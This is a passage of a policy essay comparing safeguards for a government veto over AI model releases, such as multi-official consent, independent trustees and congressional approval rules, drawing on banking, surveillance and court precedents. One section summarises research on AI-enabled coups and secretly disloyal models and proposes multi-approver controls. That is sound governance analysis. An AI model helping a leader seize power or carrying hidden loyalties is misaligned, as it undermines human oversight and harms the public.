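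The larger weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Once the possible damage is enough to bankrupt a developer, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent something ten times worse, and compensation does nothing for people who have died. Liability therefore works much better for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice than for one that could help somebody start a pandemic.

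## Requiring several officials to consent

If liability cannot deter the worst harms, a government may need the power to stop some releases in advance. The simplest way to make that power harder to abuse is multi-key consent, which requires several officials to agree to a veto. Any one of them can refuse and stop it, so an official with a grudge has to persuade all the others. Even if they give in, they know about the request and might later leak it or testify about it.

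### How much protection extra keys give

Suppose three officials must all approve a veto, and each would refuse an abusive veto half the time. If they decide independently, an abusive veto passes 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three follow the same leader, there is only one decision, and the veto passes 50 per cent of the time. If the leader is the person who wants the abusive veto, it passes almost every time.

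Requiring more officials to consent also blocks some justified vetoes. If each of three officials would independently approve a justified veto nine times in ten, all three would approve it only 72.9 per cent of the time. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, using the same assumptions.

| Who must agree | Abusive veto passes | Justified veto passes |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 50% | 90% |
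| Two independent officials | 25% | 81% |
| Three independent officials | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Any two of three independent officials | 50% | 97.2% |
| Three officials who follow one leader | 50% | 90% |
| Three officials who follow one leader, plus one outsider | 25% | 81% |

Adding one outsider halves the chance of abuse, but adding loyal cabinet members does not reduce it. A majority vote lets more of the justified vetoes through but gives no protection in this example, because each official is as likely to go along with the abuse as to refuse. It would help if officials were more likely to refuse. If each refused 80 per cent of the time, an abusive veto would pass 20 per cent of the time with one official and about 10 per cent of the time if two out of three had to consent.

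Requiring three independent officials to consent, rather than one, cuts the chance that an abusive veto passes by 37.5 percentage points and the chance that a justified one passes by 17.1 points. If both kinds are proposed equally often, the change is worthwhile only if blocking a justified veto does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as allowing an abusive one. Blocking a veto that would have prevented a pandemic does far more harm than that, even if the abusive veto frightens other critics as well as costing its target several weeks of sales. On these numbers, requiring three officials makes sense for catastrophic risks only if officials attempt abuse much more often than they find real dangers.

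But these figures probably understate how often all three officials would approve a veto in an emergency. A 90 per cent approval rate fits a case where the evidence is doubtful. If the evidence is strong enough that each official would approve 99 per cent of the time, all three approve 97 per cent of the time. The official who wants the veto can also return to a reluctant colleague with better evidence, although that takes time.

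Requiring several officials to consent to a veto does not help against favouritism, and may make it worse. A developer that wants to escape a justified veto needs only one friend among the officials, who can refuse consent and claim to have honest doubts.

### What makes key-holders independent

Officials in separate offices may still act together if the same person chose them. The three senior officials at the June 2026 emergency meeting about Anthropic's models all served the president, so requiring their signatures would probably have added little protection. Separate appointment means that different people or institutions choose the officials who must consent. For example, a chief justice might choose one and the opposition leaders in Congress another.

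A key-holder also needs removal protection, because an official whom the president can dismiss tomorrow is a weak obstacle today, whoever made the appointment.

If all the officials who must consent to a veto rely on one agency's briefing, a mistake or slanted summary in it will mislead them all. But if each sees different evidence, one of them may refuse to approve a justified veto because the crucial test result went to someone else. It is probably best to give each official the same raw evidence, their own technical advisers, and a chance to question the developer.

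Legislators have to decide what happens when the officials whose consent is required disagree. When CFIUS was divided over U.S. Steel, the decision went to the president. The law must also keep officials from choosing a route that requires fewer signatures. The Commerce Department took such a route in June when it used an is-informed letter, which S&P Global reported needs no interagency review.

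### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

The closest American model is the power to take over a failing financial company. Congress created it in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for companies whose bankruptcy would endanger the whole financial system. The government puts the company under the control of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Shareholders bear losses and the most senior managers lose their jobs, so a vindictive official could do great damage with this power.

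The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes what officials often call the "three keys process" for taking over a failing financial company. For most companies, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend the takeover. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President. The recommendations must cover eight points, including why bankruptcy is unsuitable and whether a private rescue is likely. The Secretary must make seven findings, including that the company is in default or in danger of it.

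If the company or its largest American subsidiary is a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission makes a recommendation in place of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office does so. Because the Treasury Secretary must also consent, two of the three required consents for an insurer come from the Treasury.

The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section requires at least two-thirds of the members "then serving" on each board to vote for its recommendation. With no vacancies, that means five of the Federal Reserve Board's seven members and four of the FDIC board's five. Requiring consent from boards instead of individuals has the advantage that one mistaken member cannot block a justified decision. If every member and the Secretary decided independently, with the same probabilities as before, an abusive takeover would pass about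 2 per cent of the time and a justified one about 81 per cent of the time. Requiring three individuals to consent would let through more abusive takeovers and block more justified ones. But members of a board read the same staff papers and often share a party, so the real protection is probably smaller.

A president can further weaken a board's check on abuse by leaving seats empty. If only three people served on the FDIC's board, two votes would be enough to approve a takeover, and the chance that the board approved an abusive one would rise from 19 to 50 per cent.

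If the company's directors do not consent, the Treasury Secretary must also petition the federal district court in Washington. The judicial review section, which follows *Definitions* in the U.S. Code, requires the petition to be sealed and the hearing to be confidential, though the company may object at the hearing. The judge can review only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company was failing and that it counted as a financial company. The judge therefore cannot reject the takeover on the grounds that bankruptcy would have worked or that the company posed no danger to the financial system.

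If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically. If the judge rules against the Secretary, the Secretary can immediately correct the petition and refile it. If the judge rules for the Secretary, the company can appeal, but no court can suspend the takeover during the appeal. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case while it is secret can face criminal penalties.

This procedure would stop a Secretary from seizing a plainly healthy bank, but it would do little to stop one from seizing a critic's failing bank while letting a friend's go through bankruptcy. The economist Paul Kupiec (2014) complained to Congress that Title II changes investors' property rights without prior notice or due process and with "little scope for judicial protection". Secrecy has a good purpose in banking, since news of a planned takeover could start a run. An AI developer's customers have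 no deposits to withdraw, so the government has less reason to hide a dispute over a model, although details of a security flaw might have to stay secret.

The government has never used Title II, so the three keys are untested as a safeguard against abuse. In April 2024 the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, acknowledged that people will doubt the government can handle the failure of a giant American bank under Title II until it succeeds in doing so (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

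### The bank rescue of March 2023

However, officials have used a related power that requires similar consents. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest solution for its insurance fund, which can leave large depositors with losses. Under the "systemic risk exception", it can spend more to prevent a wider crisis if two-thirds of each board recommend this and the Treasury Secretary agrees after consulting the President. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. By Sunday evening, the officials had agreed to protect every depositor at that bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend.

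The FDIC cites the speed of the 2023 decisions as evidence that the agencies could also use Title II quickly. Two boards and a cabinet secretary did agree within about two days, but the agencies already supervised the banks and had their data, and everyone involved feared what would happen when markets opened on Monday. The decisions provide little evidence about whether the boards would resist abuse, because there is no sign that anybody was trying to punish a critic or reward an ally.

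A weekend's delay would often be acceptable for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when the Commerce Department issued its June order, and the developer could switch the model off at any time. The same delay would be too long if a developer were about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

### The British double lock

Britain requires two officials to approve each warrant for its most intrusive forms of surveillance, and it uses this process thousands of times a year. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State approves a warrant and then a judicial commissioner must approve it too, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Judicial commissioners are current or former senior judges. The comparison is useful because a minister could be tempted to spy on a critic, just as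 an official could be tempted to block a critic's model.

The latest figures are in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supports the commissioners. In 2024 the commissioners considered 3,059 warrants to intercept particular people's communications and approved 3,058. They also approved 3,028 of 3,036 warrants for "targeted equipment interference", which includes hacking into phones and computers. For police hacking, the other official who must consent is a police chief, not a minister, so the equipment interference figures partly cover a different pair of officials.

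Across all the powers they review, the commissioners refused 13 of roughly 7,200 applications in one year, or fewer than one in 500. According to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), they refused few applications in 2023 and in earlier years.

### Careful ministers or deferential judges?

A low refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many applications deserved refusal. The commissioners would refuse 0.2 per cent of applications if one in 500 was improper and they caught every one, but also if one in 50 was improper and they caught only a tenth of them.

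The figures could be the result of careful work by ministers and their staff. Officials who know that a judge will read an application have a reason to drop a weak one before submitting it. The commissioners also asked for further information in 93 cases in 2024, about seven times as many as they refused. They approved most of those applications after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application.

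Refusal counts also leave out much of IPCO's scrutiny of applications for communications data, such as records of who called whom. IPCO staff decide most of these applications, and no minister sees them first. In 2024 the staff made about 320,500 decisions and rejected 65 applications outright, but they returned 9 per cent for more work. That return rate is higher than the judges' rate for warrants, which may mean that ministers' offices filter out weak warrant applications, or that IPCO's staff are stricter than its judges.

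There are also reasons to suspect that the commissioners defer to the government. The person the government wants to watch does not know about the application, so cannot argue against it, and a judge may hesitate to overrule a minister who says that lives are at risk. The commissioners are also busy. Since October 2024, 13 commissioners have each worked 80 days a year for IPCO, with an average of about seven applications each per working day in addition to inspections. In 2024 they approved every request to use communications data to identify a journalist's source, where officials might easily have a political motive.

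Care seems the better explanation for most of the approvals, because the commissioners send questions back and applicants change their requests. But the counts cannot show whether the double lock would stop a minister who wanted to spy on a critic. The published figures don't show whether any of the 13 refused applications had a political motive.

The commissioners are only partly independent of the ministers they check. The Prime Minister appoints them, and in 2025 reappointed three for another three years, according to IPCO (2025). A judge who hopes for another term has some reason not to annoy the government, though a retired judge may care little about reappointment. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4 per cent to £15.31 million for 2025/26.

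Ministers have also withheld information. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, see certain Foreign Office assessments. IPCO says this was the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged it and got the documents in September 2024, after a general election brought in a new government. His persistence suggests independence, but a key-holder in an AI emergency could not wait that long for test results.

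Britain's exception for emergencies may be the most useful part of the system to copy. In an urgent case, an official can issue a warrant without a commissioner's approval, but it lapses if a commissioner does not approve it within three working days. Officials often use this faster route, but most warrants still go through the normal one. In 2024 they used urgent procedures for 264 interception warrants, about 9 per cent of the total, and for 565 equipment interference warrants, about 19 per cent.

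### Proposals for shared authorisation of AI

None of the bills in Congress clearly requires multi-key consent for a veto over an AI model. The most detailed proposals for shared authorisation of AI come from research on preventing illegal seizures of power. Today, a leader who wants to seize power needs many soldiers and civil servants to obey, and some may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by a research organisation, warns that obedient AI systems could replace these people. Several of its proposals would make a leader ask for other people's consent again:

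- Several people would have to approve orders to a large group of autonomous weapons. Larger changes in strategy could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.
- Access to AI models without safeguards against misuse could require permission from more than one person.
- AI systems could refuse to help with research that might produce secretly disloyal models unless several individuals had signed off. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures.
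- Contracts between AI companies and governments would let either side veto especially dangerous projects or deployments.

Forethought presents its rules as preliminary. It does not say how many people should approve an order, which offices they should hold, or what should happen if one of them is unreachable in an emergency. These details matter because three signatures from a leader's loyal subordinates offer no more protection than the leader's own signature.

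Under most of these proposals, a single refusal usually leads to the safer outcome. For example, autonomous weapons stay idle if one approver refuses to let them attack. But when several officials must agree to block a dangerous model, a single refusal lets the release go ahead. Requiring several officials to consent therefore suits decisions to use a dangerous AI system better than decisions to stop one.

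Forethought's idea of requiring more approvers for larger decisions could reduce this problem. One official might be able to order a 72-hour pause, while a longer suspension would need two more signatures, including one from someone the president could not dismiss. This would let an official respond to a danger at once, while limiting a vindictive official to stopping a model for three days, compared with the 18 days that the export order against Anthropic lasted. Congress would also have to bar the official from renewing the pause over the same danger.

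Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that some would be harder to remove because other parties would have to agree. Its example is a contract with an AI company, whose terms of service a government cannot change on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows a weakness in this argument. Anthropic's contract required the company's consent for some military uses of Claude, but Secretary of War Pete Hegseth blacklisted the company when it refused to give up those limits.

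## Placing the veto with independent trustees

If several officials must consent to a veto, an official who wants to abuse it still has a say. Giving the decision to an independent trustee would remove that official's say, provided that the president could not appoint a loyalist, give the trustee orders or dismiss a trustee who disobeyed.

A single long term would make the trustee more independent, because the trustee would not need to please the government to be reappointed, as Britain's judicial commissioners might. Somebody must also be able to enforce the trustee's duty. If a law requires the trustee to prevent mass casualties but lets nobody sue a trustee who ignores that duty, compliance depends on the trustee's conscience.

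### The AIG Credit Facility Trust

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was close to bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional bank of the American central bank, offered to lend it up to $85 billion. In return the bank demanded preferred shares carrying 79.9 per cent of the votes, later reduced to 77.9 per cent.

*The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study from the New Bagehot Project, reports that the central bank's lawyers doubted whether either the New York Fed or the Treasury could legally own a controlling stake in a company. They also saw a conflict of interest, because AIG's owner and its lender might have different goals. They put the AIG shares in a trust mainly to solve these two problems, and keeping politicians away from the company was at most a side benefit.

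The New York Fed chose three trustees in consultation with the Treasury. All had run or chaired large companies, and all had links to the Federal Reserve. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, Jill Considine had sat on its board, and Douglas Foshee chaired the board of the Dallas Fed while he was a trustee. Each received $100,000 a year.

The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) gave them "absolute discretion and control" over the shares, for the sole benefit of the US Treasury. Any money would go into the government's general fund. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), in *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*, told Congress that they had to vote in the Treasury's best interests and try to maximise the value of the shares. But the agreement also limited their discretion:

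- They had to vote for four changes to AIG's charter that the New York Fed had already specified.
- They could not sell the shares without the New York Fed's approval.
- They could not join AIG's board or manage its daily business.
- They could not elect any director who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury Department in the past year.

The trustees had no fixed term. Two of them could remove the third if they agreed in good faith that this was best for the trust. The New York Fed could also remove a trustee whom it "reasonably determined" to be untrustworthy or derelict, or who had been charged with a serious crime of dishonesty. On paper, these terms protected trustees fairly well against removal. The trust was nominally irrevocable, but the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could end it at any time by withdrawing its authorisation for the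 rescue.

Hardly anyone could hold the trustees to their duties. The agreement gave enforceable rights only to its signatories, the New York Fed and the trustees, which left out AIG and the Treasury Department. A trustee who acted in good faith, and in a way "not opposed to" the Treasury's interests, was not liable. In *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, Mercatus Center testimony to Congress, the law professor J. W. Verret criticised the definition of the trustees' duty and the breadth of their immunity. Trustees who decide on AI models would also need some immunity, since a developer could otherwise threaten them with ruinous lawsuits. Congress could protect them from paying damages while still letting a developer ask a court to overturn their decision.

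### What the trustees did

The trustees received the shares in March 2009 and used them mostly to replace AIG's directors. After AIG's 2010 annual meeting, the trustees' nominees held 11 of the 13 seats on the board. The trustees also voted in 2009 on a plan to merge every 20 common shares into one, which made it possible to convert the government's preferred shares into common stock. Peter Langerman, a fund manager, replaced Foshee in February 2010, as the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Appointment of New Trustee to AIG Credit Facility Trust* (2010) records. In January 2011 AIG repaid the New York Fed, the trustees passed about 563 million common shares to the Treasury, and the trust closed. The Treasury later sold those shares for about $17.6 billion.

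Critics thought the trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust were too passive. The trustees appeared before a House committee in May 2009, when the public was angry about bonuses at AIG. They said that they had to leave daily management to the company, and that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were involved in matters such as pay. Nicola Sharpe, a law professor, argued that electing respected directors might calm the public but would not make boards better at monitoring their companies.

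Members of Congress also doubted that the trustees were independent. The New York Fed received the trustees' minutes and met with them at least once a quarter. It kept about 15 officials at AIG full time, and AIG's former chief executive testified that Federal Reserve representatives attended nearly every board meeting. The trustees did not attend any board meetings. Officials could therefore influence AIG without going through the trustees.

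Judges also disagreed about whether the trust was independent. AIG's former largest shareholder, Starr International, sued over the rescue in two courts. In 2012 a federal judge in New York found, based on the terms of the agreement, that the New York Fed did not control AIG. In 2015 Judge Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims looked at what had happened in practice, including the trustees' ties to the Federal Reserve, and concluded that the trust was not independent. An appeals court later threw out Wheeler's ruling because Starr had no right to bring the claim, and did not decide whether the trust was independent.

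The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the trust with the stakes that the Treasury managed directly in General Motors (GM), Chrysler and Citigroup. Its *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) concluded that a trust could reduce conflicts of interest and outside pressure, but would "largely remove accountability from the government" for the investment. The Treasury had also promised to be a hands-off shareholder, and on most matters it would vote its Citigroup shares in the same proportion as the other shareholders, which cancels the government's influence without a trustee. A golden share cannot work this way because no other shareholder has a golden share whose votes the government could match.

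The car company rescues show that direct control makes it easier for a government to pursue goals other than financial return. As a condition of its rescue, GM had to use its best commercial efforts to keep American production at or above 90 per cent of the level in its business plan. GAO interviewed experts who warned the Treasury against letting goals such as saving jobs interfere with its return, although one thought the return should include the value of those jobs. The AIG trustees had less room to pursue such goals because they had a duty to maximise the value of the shares.

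The AIG trust was never tested as a safeguard against political abuse. There is no public sign that anyone asked the trustees to punish a critic of the president or help an ally. Their work was also much easier than an AI trustee's would be, because they could judge their success in money and mostly voted at annual meetings. An AI trustee with the same financial duty would have a reason to let a profitable but dangerous model go ahead. Copying the trust's rule for deadlocks would also be dangerous. If only two AIG trustees were available and they disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of AIG's own independent directors. Under the same rule, an AI developer's independent directors would decide whether to block its model when the trustees were deadlocked.

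### UK Financial Investments

Britain's looser arrangement came under political pressure. In November 2008 the Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company that managed the state's shares in the banks it had rescued. The largest stake was in Royal Bank of Scotland, where the state came to own more than 80 per cent. UKFI was supposed to behave like a commercial investor and leave the banks' managers to run the banks. But the Treasury owned UKFI, so a chancellor who disliked its decisions could replace its directors.

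In January 2012 the RBS board awarded the chief executive, Stephen Hester, a bonus in shares worth just under £1 million. There was a public outcry, and the Labour opposition planned a vote against the bonus in the House of Commons. Hester gave up the bonus before the vote. UKFI could not protect the board from this pressure, because politicians put it on Hester personally and did not need UKFI to act.

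RBS announced in June 2013 that Hester would leave. The press widely reported that the chancellor, George Osborne, wanted a new chief executive to return the bank to private ownership, but the bank's chairman said the board had made the decision. Outsiders could not tell from UKFI's formal role how much the Treasury had influenced it.

Neither episode was clearly an abuse. The public owned most of the bank, and many voters thought its chief executive should not get a large bonus. But UKFI's distance from ministers did little to protect the bank from pressure once politicians cared strongly about a decision. The White House could just as easily telephone an AI developer's chief executive to apply pressure, even if a trustee held the only formal veto.

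### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

An American trustee would be harder to protect from dismissal by law than a British one. Parliament can pass a law protecting almost any official, but Congress can no longer do so for most officials who exercise the president's powers.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump claimed none of these and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection for the FTC.

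Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it on the president's behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts treated all three as executive.

On the same day, the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) reached the opposite result for the central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, after an official in his administration publicly accused her of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the law that lets a president remove governors only "for cause". Roberts relied on history, because he saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control.

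The Court also ruled that a governor must get notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them, and that judges can review whether the cause is sufficient. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep "could provide a ready pretext" for removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the decision also makes clear that a court can sometimes keep officials in their posts while they fight a dismissal. Trustees would need that protection because a president who could install a replacement during the lawsuit would get the veto anyway.

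Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that even with this protection, a president can dismiss a governor by establishing the cause more carefully. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

### Could Congress protect an AI trustee?

A trustee whose blocking power was created by statute would probably not qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception to the president's removal power. An order that forbids a company to release a model applies federal law to a private party, much as the FTC's orders do. There is also no obvious institution from the 1790s to serve as a historical parallel, as the early national banks did in *Cook*. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far for high-level executive officers, and suggests that the Court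 may look for such founding-era parallels in future cases.

A golden share gives Congress a slightly better argument. Its holder uses a right in the company's charter, as any shareholder might, and Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power. But the history in *Cook* partly weakens this argument. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, while the president appointed the other five and could remove them. Judges who applied that precedent to a golden share might well conclude that the people who represent the government's stake must answer to the president.

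The same doubt applies to the commission in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced 11 days before the rulings. If courts treated voting the public's shares in AI companies as executive power, a president could dismiss all seven commissioners, whatever the bill said about their tenure.

Congress might instead make the trustee an "inferior officer", someone who works under a department head. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some such officers, and that *Slaughter* did not explicitly address them. But the Court had described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. Someone who decides whether a leading AI model can go on sale fits that description poorly. A trustee who reported to the Commerce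 Secretary would also have little independence from the Secretary.

The decision could instead go to the Federal Reserve Board, whose members are already protected from removal. They know little about AI, but they could hire people who do. The greater danger is to the central bank itself. The dissenters in *Slaughter* complained that the Court had not explained how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble its predecessors to keep its exemption. Power over AI models would make it resemble them less, and a president angry about a blocked model could use the difference to attack its independence on interest rates.

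Congress can still set rules for how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. If a five-member board needed four votes to block a model, and the president's party held three seats, the president would need at least one member of the other party to agree.

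The president could respond by firing the two minority members, as Trump did at the FTC. If the rule required four-fifths of the members then serving, the three remaining loyalists could block the model by themselves. Congress could prevent this by requiring four votes regardless of vacancies, but then the firings would leave the board unable to block any model. A president could do this deliberately to protect an ally who had made a dangerous one.

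### Private trusts as a way round the ruling

If the trustees were not government officers, the president would have no constitutional right to dismiss them. A developer could issue a golden share to a private trust, and a group of universities, for example, could choose the trustees. A court could enforce the trust deed like any other private agreement.

The difficulty would be keeping the government out of the arrangement. The AIG trust looked private, but the New York Fed wrote the agreement, chose the trustees and controlled their defence in any lawsuit. Wheeler's ruling has no force as precedent, but it would be natural for a judge deciding whether a private trustee was really exercising government power to look past the documents, as he did, to the people in charge. Congress would probably have to authorise the arrangement too. A congressional panel that reviewed the AIG rescue noted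 that federal law forbids the government to own a corporation without specific permission from Congress, and said officials had used the trust partly to avoid violating that law.

A truly private trust would avoid these problems, but it would not give the government a veto. Officials with evidence that a model was dangerous could only ask the trustees to act. A reckless developer would have little reason to set up the trust unless officials threatened it with something worse. A president who failed to persuade the trustees could still turn to an export order like the one in June.

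### Do unelected trustees have the right to decide?

One of Roberts's arguments in *Slaughter* concerns democracy and would apply in other countries too. When several independent people share power, he wrote, voters cannot tell whom to blame. He added that officials whom the president cannot control often become more dependent on Congress, so they are still subject to politics. The AIG trustees are a fair example of the first problem, because their agreement required regular reports to the New York Fed but none to Congress or the public.

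Elections are a weak check on a veto against a single company, so voters may lose less control than Roberts's argument implies if a trustee replaces an elected official. The case for a trustee also depends on the question the trustee must answer. Elected politicians have a much better claim than trustees to decide whether to keep a steel plant open, because that means choosing between the interests of workers, shareholders and customers. But whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus is a question of fact, and an expert with nothing to gain from the answer is more likely to get it right. Deciding how much risk the public should accept involves both facts and competing interests, but a legislature could set that level in advance and leave the trustee to apply it.

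Congress could also give the trustee only the power to block a veto. An elected official would have to propose each veto and take responsibility for it, so voters would know whom to blame for an unjustified one, and no unelected person could shut down a product alone. The president could probably still dismiss a trustee who refused consent, although doing so would draw attention to a veto that the president might have preferred to keep quiet.

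A trustee who could only refuse to approve a veto could do nothing if the president chose not to block an ally's dangerous model. To correct this favouritism, the trustee would need the power to block a model against the elected government's wishes, the power that an unelected person has the weakest claim to hold.

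## Legislative approval and sunset clauses

Members of Congress have a stronger claim than an unelected trustee to overrule a president, because voters choose them too. Congress could adopt an approval rule, under which a veto over an AI model lapses after a set period unless both chambers vote to keep it, or a disapproval rule, under which the veto stands until Congress votes to end it. The choice matters because legislatures often do nothing. Party leaders control the timetable, and members who vote on a dispute between a president and one company anger someone either way.

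### *INS v. Chadha* and the arithmetic of silence

Congress used to give officials a power but keep the right to cancel individual decisions by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, an immigration judge let him stay, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to cancel that decision. The Court held that a measure changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and send it to the president to sign or reject.

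A president who has blocked an AI model can therefore reject a resolution that would unblock it. Congress can override the president only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can keep the block in place even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to lift it.

An approval rule shifts the burden to the president, who will readily sign a resolution supporting the block but first needs a majority in each chamber to pass it.

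| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes needed to end a block that the president wants to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval without the president's signature (before *Chadha*) | Block continues | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
| Disapproval by joint resolution (since *Chadha*) | Block continues | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Approval by joint resolution | Block ends | None: a majority in either chamber only has to be missing |

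An approval rule can also end a justified block. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to close debate, so 41 senators could stop an approval resolution unless the law guaranteed a vote by simple majority. Even with that guarantee, a developer with enough allies in one chamber to defeat the resolution could get a dangerous model back on sale.

### The record of the National Emergencies Act

The best evidence on disapproval rules comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Declaring an emergency gives a president special powers under other laws, including powers to freeze property and restrict trade. Congress passed the act after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, one declared by President Truman in 1950. The original act let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. According to the amendment notes published by govinfo, the government's document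 service, Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution in 1985, after *Chadha*.

Each emergency also ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). This is a sunset clause, but the president it is meant to restrain can renew the power alone. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies declared up to 24 June 2026, more than 40 of which presidents had renewed in the previous 12 months. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was then in its 47th year.

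By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end national emergencies, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it.

The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli said in 1975 that Congress was "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but the Congressional Research Service found no later public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency until the 109th Congress, which began in 2005. Members ignore the duty because nobody can enforce it.

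Many of these emergencies support sanctions that both parties favour, and Congress may not have wanted to end them. The 2019 border emergency is a better test of whether Congress can end an emergency it opposes. President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him about $1.4 billion. He then declared an emergency to take more from military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both chambers passed a second resolution that September, which Trump also vetoed. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override him, short of the two-thirds majority required.

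Majorities in both chambers twice rejected a use of emergency powers that bypassed their own spending decision, but the emergency continued until President Biden ended it in January 2021. Under an approval rule, the Democratic majority in the House could have ended it in 2019 by declining to act.

A determined majority can also prevent a vote. In 2025 Trump used an emergency over fentanyl to impose tariffs on Canadian goods. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency, but House Republicans adopted a rule that barred a floor vote on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The ban expired in February 2026 after three Republicans refused to extend it, and the House then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency. Within an hour Trump threatened retribution against the Republicans who had voted against him. The last action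 listed in Congress Docket's *H.J.Res. 72* is the resolution's referral to a Senate committee the next day. The Supreme Court ended the tariffs later that month by ruling that the emergency law did not authorise them.

These votes do not show exactly what an approval rule would have produced. Some Republicans who disliked the tariffs voted to keep them because Trump would have vetoed the resolution anyway, so he might have lost by more if he had been unable to veto the result. Other members may have found it easy to rebel because they knew their votes would change nothing. An approval rule would also have left some emergencies in place. For example, the Senate rejected a resolution to end Trump's energy emergency by 51 votes to 47, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 71 (119th)*.

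### Reversing the default

Members of both parties have proposed ending national emergencies automatically unless Congress approves them. The National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025 (govinfo) would end each emergency after 20 Senate sitting days and 20 House sitting days unless Congress enacts a resolution of approval. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 version of the ARTICLE ONE Act set the limit at 30 days. The *Article One Act* text that Representative Chip Roy's office published in June 2026 would also require Congress to approve each renewal.

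An AI developer would want a bill to count calendar days rather than sitting days. Twenty sitting days usually take more than a month, and an order issued just before the August recess could last well into the autumn.

Neither bill would have covered the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not use an emergency declaration. But Congress could put the same rule into an AI law. A 30-day limit would have strengthened Anthropic's negotiating position, because the company would have known the order would lapse on 12 July unless both chambers approved it. The four representatives who sent Lutnick 12 questions could have refused to vote for the order until he answered them. The limit would not have ended the order sooner, since Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days.

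An approval rule lets officials act immediately and seek consent afterwards, so it causes little delay in a real emergency. Party loyalty would have limited how much it protected Anthropic in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. From January 2027, a Republican president would need a Democratic Congress to approve.

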